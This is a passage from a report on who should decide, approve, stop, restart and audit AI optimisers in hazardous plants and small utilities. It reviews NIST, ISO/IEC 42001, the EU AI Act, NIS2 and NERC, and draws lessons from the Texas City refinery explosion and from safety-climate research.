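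| Accept residual risk | Plant manager, up to 0.00005 runaways a year | Process-safety engineer | To the chief executive between 0.00005 and 0.0001; nobody may accept more |
| Stop the AI | Operator on shift | Nobody | Never; the operator tells a control engineer afterwards |
| Restart the AI | Control engineer who has found the cause | Operator on shift | To the plant manager if the SIS acted or an intruder may be involved |
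| Audit all of this | Auditor from outside the plant | Anyone the auditor asks | To the board if the same fault turns up twice |

In the plant's own copy, names and deputies should replace the job titles.

The process-safety engineer calculates the risk, and the plant manager decides whether to accept it. The roles are separate because a manager under pressure to raise output could choose assumptions that make the risk look acceptable, while an engineer has no say over the budget for reducing it.

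With the optimiser and a separate alarm, the estimated risk is 0.00005 reactor runaways a year, just within the limit that the plant manager may accept. If the engineers then find that the AI's error would also silence the alarm in 5% of dangerous demands, the risk rises to about 0.00007 and the decision moves to the chief executive. If the alarm relied entirely on the AI's estimate, the risk would be 0.0005 and nobody could approve it. These estimates are rough, so the engineer should also give a pessimistic one, which should be used to determine who signs. With one demand a year instead of 0.5, even the version with the separate alarm would need the chief executive's approval.

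The limits have to apply to the reactor's total risk. The optimiser adds 0.00004 runaways a year to the original 0.00001. Three AI projects that each added that much would raise the total to 0.00013 a year, although each would look acceptable alone.

One person can stop the AI, but restarting it may require approval from several, because a needless stop loses a few hours of savings while a mistaken restart could repeat the fault. If the security chief and the process-safety engineer can't agree on how much authority the AI should have, it should keep the lower of the two levels under discussion until the chief executive decides.

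The supplier has duties under its contract but makes no decisions in this structure. It can't accept the residual risk, because its staff don't work near the reactor and its contract probably caps what it would pay after an accident. CISA and its partners write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", and at a plant those people work for the owner.

An audit can be simple. The auditor picks ten changes from the PLC's log and looks for the approval of each, which exposes any changes that nobody approved. The auditor then picks ten approvals and checks that the PLC has the limits set in each, in case someone approved a change with conditions that nobody carried out.

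### Committee, existing reviews or both

A company with several plants also has to decide where these people meet. No published work seems to compare the usual arrangements in industrial plants, so the arguments for each depend on how it would probably work and fail.

A central AI committee lets plants share scarce expertise. Few plants employ someone who can judge a neural network's training data, but a company with 12 plants can afford one or two such people. The committee can also keep one inventory, negotiate one set of contract terms and notice when several plants are buying the same model.

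The main weakness is the committee's distance from the plants. If each of the 12 plants submits two proposals a month and the committee meets for two hours a month, it has five minutes for each proposal. Its members won't discover in that time that the data historian never recorded the backup pump. They will approve proposals that look tidy, and plant staff may then treat the approval as proof that somebody checked them.

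Requiring more signatures doesn't necessarily catch more errors. If three reviewers each miss 30% of serious errors and work independently, all three will miss about 3% of them. If the second and third sign because the first did, the group will still miss 30%. The company can test whether reviewers are checking for themselves by occasionally submitting a proposal with a known error, such as an alarm that depends on the AI it should be checking. Somebody's job should also be to argue against a proposal. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) puts independent challenge under the same heading as internal audit in a framework for examining how banks use AI.

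The second arrangement adds AI to the plant's existing process-safety and security reviews. The reviewers know the equipment, and hazardous plants in the United States must already review changes to their processes. This arrangement also avoids creating a new body that could delay urgent repairs, and nobody has to decide whether a product counts as AI before reviewing it.

Separate safety and security reviews can miss risks created by the combination of their decisions. Suppose the safety team gives an alarm full credit as an independent layer of protection, while the security team moves the alarm software onto the optimiser's server because one server is easier to patch than two. Each decision makes sense within its own review, but a single intruder or crash can now disable both the alarm and the optimiser. Neither team may know enough about machine learning to ask what data the model learned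 from, and an AI feature that arrives in a routine software update may not trigger either review.

In a mixed arrangement, the central group writes the minimum requirements, keeps the inventory and lends its specialists to the plants, while each plant reviews its own proposals. Only proposals for AI at step 3 or above go to the central group. The plant's safety and security engineers review every proposal together in one meeting, using one drawing that shows both the layers of protection and the network connections. If they had reviewed the alarm server this way, they would probably have seen the problem within minutes.

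Mixed arrangements can fail because people will describe projects in ways that keep them below the threshold. For example, an optimiser might be classed as advisory because an operator approves its set points once each morning. The threshold should therefore depend on what the AI can physically change, and the auditor should check a few of the projects that stayed below it. A mixed arrangement still looks best for a company with several hazardous plants. A company with one plant can hold its existing reviews jointly and hire an outside specialist when it needs one.

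### A water utility with five employees

A small utility can't put a different person in each of ten rows. A hypothetical utility serving 4,000 people has a general manager, three operators and an office clerk. A contractor looks after its computers and controls, and the town council acts as its board. A supplier offers it AI that runs the pumps when electricity is cheap. If the AI lets the storage tank run low, pressure in the pipes may drop and allow contamination in.

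| Decision | Who makes it |
| --- | --- |
| Propose | Any employee |
| Check hazards and security | An engineer from a neighbouring utility, with the contractor |
| Approve and accept residual risk | General manager for AI that reads or advises; town council for AI that runs pumps |
| Stop | Operator on duty |
| Restart | General manager, after the contractor has found the cause |
| Audit | A second outside engineer, once a year |

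One person can hold several of these roles, but it is unsafe for people to approve their own proposals or for the contractor to check a product it sells. The operator on duty may be asleep at home when the AI fails, so giving them the right to stop it isn't enough. A float switch in the tank should also start the pumps when the level is low, whatever the AI is doing.

An outside review can use up much of the money that AI saves. Suppose the utility spends $60,000 a year on pumping and the AI saves 10%, or $6,000. After paying $2,500 for a licence and $3,000 for two days of an outside engineer's time, the utility would keep $500. If five utilities with the same product shared one review, each would keep $2,900. But an ordinary timer that achieved two-thirds of the saving would save $4,000 at almost no cost. A utility that can't find or afford an independent reviewer should not let AI run its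 pumps, and it may lose little by doing without it.

### What the voluntary frameworks add

The best-known framework for such decisions is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. It sorts the work into four functions:

| Function | What the organisation does | At the reactor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Govern | Sets policies, roles and oversight | The decision table |
| Map | Works out the AI's purpose, setting and possible harms | HAZOP and STPA |
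| Measure | Tests and tracks the risks | Acceptance tests and drift charts |
| Manage | Decides what to do about the risks, and does it | Operating limits, fallback and restarts |

The four functions are general enough for almost any AI, and *NIST AI RMF Targets Frontier Risk After Slowdown Call* (Chen, 2026) recommends them to teams that build the most advanced models. An owner can use them to notice missing work. For example, a plant may test its AI carefully but never have decided who may switch it back on. The functions don't help with engineering decisions, such as how much cooling a reactor needs.

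The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Those changes would make little difference to how the framework is used to manage the risks of AI in a reactor's control systems.

The profile that NIST plans for critical infrastructure should be more useful. According to *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), it will help operators describe what they need from AI in terms that developers and suppliers can act on. Its subjects include predictable behaviour, safe failure, old equipment and limited resources. In April, NIST was still asking for examples of governance problems specific to OT, and of existing policies that need reinterpreting to make sense for AI in infrastructure. It doesn't seem to have published a draft of the profile since. NIST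 promises to announce any progress on a mailing list, which owners can join from the *Concept Note* page.

The draft of SP 800-82r4 is further along. NIST has reorganised its risk management material around the Govern function of its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which covers the organisation's circumstances, risk strategy, roles, policies, oversight and suppliers. NIST has also expanded its guidance on how OT risks fit into company-wide risk management. Because the Govern function deals with cybersecurity, an owner could do all of this well and still overheat the reactor. The process-safety engineer therefore needs a role in the same structure.

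The draft *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) proposes using the risk registers of individual systems to build one risk profile for the whole enterprise. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the registers cover OT and "super intelligence", and express risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them. This would help a chief executive see that three plants depend on one AI supplier. For physical hazards, the register should also show the yearly chance of an accident, because readers who see only a sum of money may weigh it against profit.

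NIST has also drafted a profile on AI and cybersecurity. According to the National Law Review, the draft proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each part of the Cybersecurity Framework. These priorities could help a small team decide where to start.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for managing AI across an organisation, and independent auditors can certify companies against it. It requires senior managers to set an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must also assess risks and effects, carry out internal audits and correct any problems they find. The certificate covers how a company manages AI, within a stated scope, so it doesn't prove that any particular model is safe. A supplier might hold one that covers its office chatbots but not the optimiser it supplies. CISA and its partners warn that current international AI standards mostly suit IT. An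 owner who already runs management systems for quality and safety could add the useful parts of ISO/IEC 42001 to those without seeking a certificate.

### What is law and what is advice

NIST frameworks and the joint guidance are voluntary for private owners, though a contract, an insurer or a regulator's licence may make parts of them compulsory. The table separates voluntary documents from binding ones.

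| Document | Status for a private owner | What it asks about responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint guidance of December 2025 | Voluntary | Clear roles, committed leaders, regular audits |
| NIST frameworks and SP 800-82 | Voluntary | Policies, roles and oversight |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary unless a contract requires it | Management policy, internal audit and review |
| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties for infrastructure from 2 December 2027 | Competent people with authority to oversee high-risk AI |
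| NIS2 | EU directive that each country writes into its own law | Company leaders approve and oversee security measures |
| NERC's security standards | Binding for owners of the North American bulk power system, including in the United States | One named senior manager |
| US process-safety rules | Law for plants with large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals | Authorised changes, and an audit at least every three years |
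| America's Water Infrastructure Act | Law for US community water systems serving more than 3,300 people | A risk assessment, including automated systems, at least every five years |

The invented water utility falls under the last of these because it serves 4,000 people. Its council can't treat the security of the pump controls as optional, even though the act contains no special rules for AI.

### The EU AI Act

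The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The European Parliament approved the change on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the amendments entered into force on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

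AI in infrastructure is high-risk only if it meets three conditions, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald. It must be intended for use as a safety component. It must help to run road traffic or important digital infrastructure, or to supply water, gas, electricity or heat. The organisation using it must also have been designated by its government as a critical entity under a separate EU directive. The same AI can therefore be high-risk at a large waterworks but not at a small one.

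A chemical plant supplies none of these things, so the reactor fails the second condition and its optimiser falls outside this part of the Act, however dangerous the reactor is. AI in such a plant could still be high-risk by the other route, if it is a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, as some pressure equipment does. For machinery, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) instead directs the European Commission to add requirements for AI safety components to the EU's machinery rules.

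The first condition is the hardest to apply. Under the amending regulation (EUR-Lex), AI has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is meant solely to assist users or optimise performance. However, the amended definition of a safety component (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) also includes components whose failure endangers health, safety or property. For example, AI that a supplier sells to a designated waterworks to save chlorine optimises performance, but a fault could leave the water untreated. The European Parliament describes the optimisation exemption as applying where a malfunction poses no health or safety risk, so this system may not qualify.

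The Commission takes a narrower view in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. In McCann FitzGerald's summary, the AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The Commission's examples, listed in the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, show how fine the line is:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
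| --- | --- |
| An AI pressure sensor that monitors a water network | Maintenance forecasts for a gas pipeline with independent safety systems |
| A forecast of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | A forecast of electricity demand |
| Detection of unusual grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Detection of unusual grid data for an operator to check |

A supplier could honestly describe the same product in either of the ways in the last row. The Commission also puts forecasts of grid imbalances outside the high-risk group because it sees no direct link to harm, although it acknowledges that a forecasting error could affect grid stability.

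The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that keeping a person in the loop doesn't take AI out of the high-risk group, so advisory AI can be high-risk. A supplier can't use a disclaimer to avoid the high-risk classification if its advertising suggests a high-risk use. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Act's scope may also grow, since the Commission is monitoring proposals to include systems integral to the reliability and continuity of infrastructure.

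The Act makes parts of the decision table legal duties for owners of high-risk AI. The owner must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, keep the AI's logs for at least six months, and suspend the system and tell the supplier if it may present a risk. An owner who gives an AI system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's much longer list of duties. An engineer at a designated waterworks could accidentally do this by connecting a maintenance model to a safety alarm, which is one reason the table assigns decisions about such connections to the plant manager.

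According to McCann FitzGerald, AI in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt from these rules unless its design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This gives private owners a reason to install AI early and then avoid improving it. It is unclear when retraining counts as a significant design change, so the owner should record what changed in each version.

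Suppliers can't yet rely on a full set of finished standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. The rest were still in development.

### Management duties under NIS2 and NERC

NIS2, a 2022 EU cybersecurity directive, covers many plants that the AI Act's infrastructure rules do not. It applies to most medium-sized and large companies in energy, water, chemicals and several other sectors, so it would probably apply to the reactor's owner. It has no separate rules for AI, but an optimiser on the plant network is one of the systems the company must protect.

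Under NIS2, a company's management body must approve its cybersecurity measures and oversee how staff carry them out. Its members must take training, and national law must allow authorities to hold them liable for breaches. The board can therefore delegate the work to the security chief, but it remains responsible. The company must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. Staff who find an altered model file therefore can't wait for the next monthly meeting to report it.

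The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the bulk power system, which become binding in the United States once the federal energy regulator approves them. Each company must name one senior manager with overall authority and responsibility for meeting the standards, and must document any delegation of that manager's powers. For the more important control systems, the company must also authorise and record software changes. A new version of an AI program on such a system would normally count as a change. It is less clear whether a retrained model inside the same program also counts, but a cautious owner would treat it as a change.

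These laws mainly cover security. A board could approve every measure that NIS2 requires without learning that the reactor's cooling margin had shrunk, so the owner also needs the process-safety reviews that other laws require.

### Should OT security rules be mandatory?

The US government has no general binding rules for OT security, and some experts want it to start with its own buildings. Greig (2026) reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition (OTCC) asked CISA in October to issue a binding directive for federal civilian agencies. The directive would require each agency to name a senior official or office responsible for OT, list its equipment, separate its networks, control remote access and verify its backups. CISA declined to comment. OTCC's founders include Claroty and Nozomi Networks, which sell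 products that agencies might buy to comply.

The argument for naming an official is the strongest part of the proposal. An outside security specialist told Greig that in most facilities one team is responsible for the cooling and power systems, while the chief information officer is responsible for the network. Somebody has to be responsible for both before anyone can act on the rest of the list. The same gap in responsibility exists between a plant's safety and security reviews.

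OTCC points to recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. But its directive would bind only federal civilian agencies, not those utilities. OTCC hopes other owners would copy it because it would show what the government considers good practice.

OTCC's other main evidence is a Government Accountability Office finding that, two years after the deadline, only 7 of 22 civilian agencies had fully met White House requirements to list their networked OT and similar devices. OTCC takes this as proof that guidance isn't enough, but it can also support the other side, because the agencies were already under a requirement and most of them missed it. They lacked someone to check and enforce it, so a directive would help only if CISA did both.

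Opponents of mandatory rules have won before. In March 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas, Iowa and two water-industry associations challenged the requirement in court, arguing that EPA had exceeded its powers and that small utilities would struggle with the cost. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement in July, and EPA withdrew it in October.

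The objection about cost is serious for a utility with five employees, and detailed rules about AI would also soon be out of date because the techniques change every few months. Cost is a much weaker objection to basic rules. According to Greig, many of the devices hit in the water attacks had default passwords or none, or should never have been on the internet. Changing a password, disconnecting a modem and writing down who is responsible for the controls would take the small utility a few days at most. Rules requiring these steps would not need rewriting when a new kind of AI arrives.

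## What leadership commitment requires and whether it works

Senior leaders control the budgets, bonuses and promotions that determine whether people dare to use the formal authority a decision table gives them. CISA and its partners call commitment from senior leaders, including the chief executive and the security chief, "essential" for governing AI in OT. They say it helps ensure that leaders consider AI's security risks alongside its functionality.

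The agencies cite no evidence that leadership commitment works, and no published study seems to have tested it for AI in industrial plants. The closest evidence is older and comes from investigations of a refinery explosion in 2005 and from surveys that compare workers' opinions of their managers with injury records.

### Commitment that an outsider can check

Almost any chief executive will say that safety comes first, so saying so is weak evidence of commitment. In October 2000, after serious incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland, BP's chief executive told staff that the company would learn from them. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) later found that several BP managers, including top executives, knew little about the lessons from Grangemouth.

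An auditor, insurer or new board member can check five acts more easily than a leader's sincerity:

| What leaders do | Evidence to ask for | Sign that it exists only on paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set a written limit on risk before buying AI | The signed limit, such as 0.0001 runaways a year, and its date | No proposal has ever changed because of it |
| Pay for upkeep as well as purchase | Actual spending on retraining, tests and drills, next to the plan | These are the first costs to go when profits fall |
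| Let operators stop the AI without penalty | The log of stops, and the next appraisal of each operator who made one | Operators say in private that they would phone a manager first |
| Base bonuses on more than output | The bonus formula and last year's payments | Managers got full bonuses while safety tests were overdue |
| Read performance figures beside safety, security and reliability figures | The last four board reports and the minutes | Nobody on the board has asked about anything but savings |

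Upkeep is probably the easiest of these to neglect. The generator system in the earlier example cost $200,000 to install and $60,000 a year to maintain. That comes to $800,000 over ten years before discounting, so a board that approves only the purchase has funded a quarter of the total cost.

A year with no logged stops may mean that the AI behaved well or that operators were afraid to stop it. Drills can help distinguish the two, because they show whether operators stop the AI when it is clearly wrong.

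### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. A distillation tower overfilled, relief valves opened, and flammable liquid shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it safely. The explosions and fires killed 15 people, all in or near office trailers close to the stack, and injured 180 others. Financial losses exceeded $1.5 billion.

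Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid in the tower was 48 metres deep, but the control system showed 2.4 metres. Managers had known before the start-up that the level instrument was faulty, and nobody had repaired it.

CSB looked for causes well beyond the control room. Between 1992 and 1999, the refinery's owners cut its fixed costs by 52% and its maintenance spending by 41%. BP, which took over the refinery when it merged with Amoco, set a target of 25% cost cuts in 1999. It ordered another 25% cut for 2005, although the refinery had just made more than $1 billion in a year. The refinery's manager argued that the 2005 cut was too deep, and BP restored less than half of it.

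BP disputed the importance of the cuts, saying its own investigation had not found budget decisions to be a critical factor or immediate cause (Oil & Gas Journal, *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*). It also disagreed with parts of CSB's final report but did not elaborate (Dittrick, 2007, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*). But an internal BP analysis in 2002 had linked the plant's poor condition to a decade of falling maintenance spending, which supports CSB's account.

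A second inquiry was less sure about BP's motives. BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) on the CSB's recommendation. It is usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US secretary of state James Baker, and its members included Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA. The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people. They could not determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety money to cut costs, but they found that the company had not always provided enough.

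Both inquiries found that BP had relied on the wrong measure. It mostly tracked personal injuries, such as falls and cuts, rather than process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and toxic releases. Personal injuries at Texas City had fallen by 70%, but the number of times material escaped from the refinery's equipment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

Bonuses reinforced the mistake. Cost measures determined 50% of the site's bonus and safety only 10%. For 2003–2004, the only safety measure was the official injury rate, which excludes deaths. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004, but BP's managers still raised the site's bonus.

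Many people at the refinery saw the danger. A safety plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees reported an exceptional fear of catastrophe. The consultants thought the refinery's manager was strongly committed to safety but lacked the resources to deal with severe hazards. The warnings became weaker as they moved up the company. A 2004 summary for BP's chief executive described "real advancements" in safety and left out the three deaths.

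Like most accident investigations, these inquiries worked backwards from a disaster, which makes warnings look clearer than they did at the time. Neither inquiry compared BP with companies that had cut costs as deeply without an explosion. The panel found complacency and tolerance of serious deviations at all five of BP's US refineries, only one of which had suffered a disaster on this scale. That fits the view that poor leadership makes accidents more likely, but it doesn't show by how much. According to *Browne leadership lambasted over Texas safety lapses* (Foley, 2007), the panel also thought many failings might have been avoided if BP's chief executive had led on operational safety as he had on the environment, but that judgement can't be tested.

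### What carries over to AI

Neither inquiry attributed the explosion to AI, so Texas City is evidence only about how companies manage dangerous plants. But the owner of a plant that uses AI faces a similar financial temptation, and can usually skip retraining or a drill this year without an accident, as the refinery's managers put off repairs. The optimiser's output figures don't measure how close the reactor is to a runaway reaction, but they could still reassure a board, as injury rates reassured BP.

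AI is harder to manage partly because its problems are harder to see. Much of the danger at Texas City came from worn equipment, and leaks and overdue inspections made it visible. A model can drift without any such signs, and operators who have worked with it for six months may not notice anything wrong. Leaders therefore can't count on the kind of warnings that the refinery's workers gave.

In another respect, bad news about AI is easier for a leader to act on, provided the plant has kept its fallback in working order. The refinery needed years of expensive repairs, while the reactor's owner can switch off the optimiser and go back to 80 °C within minutes.

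Better software could also have helped the operator. The main screen showed the liquid leaving the unit but not the liquid entering it. If someone had been willing to pay for it, a simple calculation comparing the two could have revealed that the tower was filling up, without any need for AI.

### Research on commitment and injuries

Psychologists mostly study leadership and safety by surveying workers about safety climate, meaning how workers perceive their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. They then compare the answers with injuries. The surveys usually cover management's commitment to safety.

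Beus, Payne and colleagues combined many such studies in a 2010 meta-analysis, *Safety Climate and Injuries*. They separated studies that counted injuries after the survey from those that counted injuries before it. The table gives some of their results for groups of workers. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means that better ratings go with fewer injuries.

| Came first | Came later | Correlation | Samples | Combined size |
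| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rating of management's commitment | Injuries | −0.30 | 10 | 431 |
| Injuries | Rating of management's commitment | −0.22 | 6 | 120 |
| Rating of safety climate | Injuries | −0.24 | 11 | 448 |
| Injuries | Rating of safety climate | −0.29 | 10 | 251 |
| Rating of management's safety practices | Injuries | −0.09 | 6 | 195 |

A correlation of −0.30 is modest, with differences in commitment ratings accounting for about 9% of the variation in injuries. If ratings and injuries both followed a bell curve, about 60 in 100 groups with above-average ratings would have fewer injuries than average, compared with 40 in 100 groups with below-average ratings. Even so, commitment had the most consistent link to later injuries of any part of safety climate that Beus and colleagues examined.

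Past injuries predicted a group's safety climate slightly better than the climate predicted future injuries, presumably because people who see colleagues get hurt think less of their employer. A correlation between climate and injuries may therefore partly reflect the effect of injuries on climate. Surveying workers before counting injuries doesn't fully solve this problem, because a dangerous machine could injure people one year, lower the survey ratings the next and injure more people the year after, whoever is in charge.

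The weak result for safety practices makes it harder to justify turning commitment into a list of acts. With only six small samples, the true correlation in a given setting could plausibly be anywhere from −0.69 to 0.52, so the result doesn't show that practices are useless. But the case for the five acts rests on Texas City and on reasoning about incentives, not on experiments.

In a larger 2009 meta-analysis of 90 studies, Christian, Bradley and colleagues found that, of all the factors they examined, a group's shared safety climate had the strongest association with accidents and injuries. Most of the studies, however, were one-off surveys in which the same workers rated their workplace and reported their own injuries or behaviour. A worker in a bad mood may answer both sets of questions negatively, which creates a correlation even if management has no effect. Very few researchers changed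 what managers did and then measured the result. One apparent exception is a 1984 paper-mill study in which observers recorded whether 17 groups followed safety rules.

Company injury records are not skewed by mood, but they are incomplete. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit which suggested that up to two-thirds of workers' injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or losing a bonus. A harsh manager could therefore have fewer recorded injuries than a good one.

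For an owner worried about explosions, the biggest limitation of these studies is that most of them counted everyday injuries. Those in which the climate survey came first followed groups for about nine months on average, and climate ratings predicted injuries less well over longer periods. A reactor with 0.00005 runaways a year would have one every 20,000 years on average, so surveys of this kind can provide little evidence about that risk. At Texas City, injuries fell while escapes of material rose, so a manager can reduce one without reducing the other.

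### Bonuses and board reports

Giving safety a larger share of a bonus does little to discourage managers from risking rare accidents. In an invented example, the reactor's plant manager can earn a bonus of $40,000, with 50% for cost and 10% for safety, the same shares as at Texas City. Skipping a $10,000 round of tests on the optimiser would let the manager meet the cost target and collect $20,000. If skipping them also added 0.0001 to the yearly chance of a runaway, the manager's expected loss from the safety part would be 40 cents. Raising safety to half the bonus would increase that loss to $2.

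It works better to make the whole bonus conditional on safety work, so that the manager would get nothing for cost savings while a required test or repair was overdue. Some evidence from the Texas City refinery supports rewarding such work directly. The refinery's closure rate for process-safety tasks fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the manager responsible said the rate had fallen since the company dropped it from the bonus formula. Budgets were also tight in those years, so the change in the formula may not have been the only reason.

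People can game this condition as well. The CSB found that staff at Texas City ticked off safety checks they hadn't done, so an auditor should inspect a sample of the finished work. Rewarding people for having few incidents is worse because it pays them to hide incidents. A security chief, for instance, should earn more for fixing the weaknesses that testers find than for reporting a year with few incidents.

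Boards need a similar correction. CISA and its partners recommend performance indicators that measure how effective the AI is, but a board that sees only those would be in BP's position. Board reports can use the same pairing as the acceptance sheet, with each performance figure beside one that would get worse if the plant were achieving it in a dangerous way:

| Good news | Figure to put beside it | What a bad result might mean |
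| --- | --- | --- |
| Output is up 3% | Safety: the smallest amount of spare cooling that quarter | The extra product came out of the safety margin |
| Maintenance costs are down 15% | Safety: overdue inspections, and faults the model missed in machines it rated healthy | The plant saved money by not looking |
| The optimiser ran for 95% of operating hours | Reliability: how often the fallback took over, and how crews did without the AI | The plant is losing the ability to manage alone |
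| The supplier fixes faults within a day | Security: how long the supplier's connection stayed open outside approved visits | Quick support depends on a permanent way in |
| Eight plants use AI, up from five | All three: changes for which the auditor found no approval | The company is adding AI faster than it can review it |

Some of these figures, such as the number of overdue inspections, should give early warning, while others, such as the number of fallbacks, should record failures that have already happened. The Baker Panel wanted BP's board to monitor both kinds. It also recommended that an independent monitor report to the board every year for at least five years, so that directors would not depend entirely on what managers chose to tell them.

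The board should see figures for each plant, because averages can hide the worst one. If no tests are overdue at 11 plants and 40% of tests are overdue at the twelfth, the company average is about 3%. BP combined its refineries' results as they moved up the organisation, and the panel found that senior executives' formal reports no longer showed refineries separately. CSB's chair, Carolyn Merritt, said process safety deserved as much scrutiny as companies give their financial controls, the Arizona Daily Star reported.

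### How the balance erodes

Savings from AI appear in the accounts every month, but avoided accidents don't. Suppose the reactor's owner saves money by scrapping the separate temperature sensor and basing the alarm on the AI's own estimate. In the earlier calculation, this raised the risk from 0.00005 to 0.0005 runaways a year. At the higher rate, about 399 of every 400 owners who made this mistake would see five years of savings and no runaway.

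The decision could still lose much more money than it saves. If a runaway cost $1.5 billion, as Texas City did, the extra risk would cost an average of $675,000 a year, while the optimiser saves $100,000. A runaway in one reactor would probably do less damage, but any runaway costing more than about $222 million would cancel the savings on average, even before counting deaths.

Uneventful months also change what people regard as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. Engineers had found damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Something similar happened at Texas City. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of its level instrument in more than three-quarters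 of start-ups. Operators didn't report this, and managers didn't review the records.

With AI, the same process could happen through small extensions of authority. The owner might raise the optimiser's maximum set point by one degree every few months, each time because nothing went wrong at the old limit:

| Maximum set point (°C) | 80 | 81 | 82 | 83 | 84 | 85 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
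| Spare cooling with a clean jacket | 50% | 42% | 35% | 28% | 21% | 15% |

No single step reduces the margin by more than eight percentage points, but together the steps remove more than two-thirds of it and break the owner's 20% rule. The margins are even smaller when the jacket is fouled, which may not have happened during a few months without incident.

Extending the AI's authority can be reasonable if the owner has tested the new limit under bad conditions, such as running at 83 °C with a dirty jacket and a failed pump. A summer without problems at 82 °C isn't enough. Before each extension, the owner can write down what evidence the next one will require, and can compare each proposal with the original hazard analysis rather than the latest limit. Permission for active AI could also expire after a year, so that somebody has to argue for renewing it.

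Some warning signs from Texas City have close equivalents in a plant with AI:

| At Texas City | With AI | Countermeasure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated start-ups outside the instrument's range became routine | The optimiser keeps hitting its limits and nobody asks why | After a set number of hits, the PLC returns to 80 °C until an engineer explains them |
| Process-safety tasks fell behind | Retests and drift investigations fall behind | The AI may only advise once one is 30 days late |
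| Managers put off repairs to keep to schedule | A new model enters service before its tests are finished | Someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the date approves it |
| Staff feared the consequences of reporting incidents | Crews stop reporting near-misses | The auditor compares the PLC's log with the crews' reports |
| Leaders changed frequently | Nobody remembers why the limit is 82 °C | Engineers record the reason beside each limit |

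A company can have another fatal accident even after a famous disaster. CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025), published for the twentieth anniversary of the Texas City explosion, connects that accident with a later fatal fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, one of the five refineries that the Baker Panel had examined.

### The cost of caution

A leader who demands all of this may delay AI that would have made the plant safer, leaving its present risks in place. A committee that refuses every proposal will also never be held responsible for an AI accident. Texas City supports this objection to some extent. The refinery was dangerous partly because its owners had refused to spend money on better equipment. In 2004, its managers told a senior BP executive that they would rely on people and procedures where possible rather than buy new hardware, and acknowledged that this left a "shrinking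 margin for human error".

Adding safety programmes doesn't necessarily make a plant safer. The Baker Panel found that BP's head office had sent its refineries so many well-meant initiatives that staff were overloaded. In 2004, Texas City recorded 48,000 observations of how people worked under a programme that didn't usually cover process safety. A plant could waste as much effort on AI forms that don't address process safety.

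Whether waiting is safer depends on what the AI could make worse. Suppose a new model would cut the reactor's risk from 0.00005 to 0.00001 runaways a year if it worked, but raise it to 0.0005 if it had a hidden flaw that also silenced the alarm. Using the model now would be safer than testing it for another year only if the chance of such a flaw were below about 8%, and few owners could be that confident about a new product.

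A model avoids most of this problem if it can only stop the feed early and has an independent alarm and trip as backup. The owner could start using it much sooner if needless stops are harmless. A company that spends money on separate sensors and a working fallback can therefore adopt AI faster and more safely. A leader who cuts that spending to pay for more AI will eventually have to choose between adopting it slowly and taking an unmeasured risk.

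Boards should also see the harm their caution can cause. Their reports could list the AI proposals awaiting a decision, how long each has been pending, and any failures in that time that the AI might have prevented. For example, directors should be told if two generators break down during the four months that a read-only maintenance model is awaiting approval.
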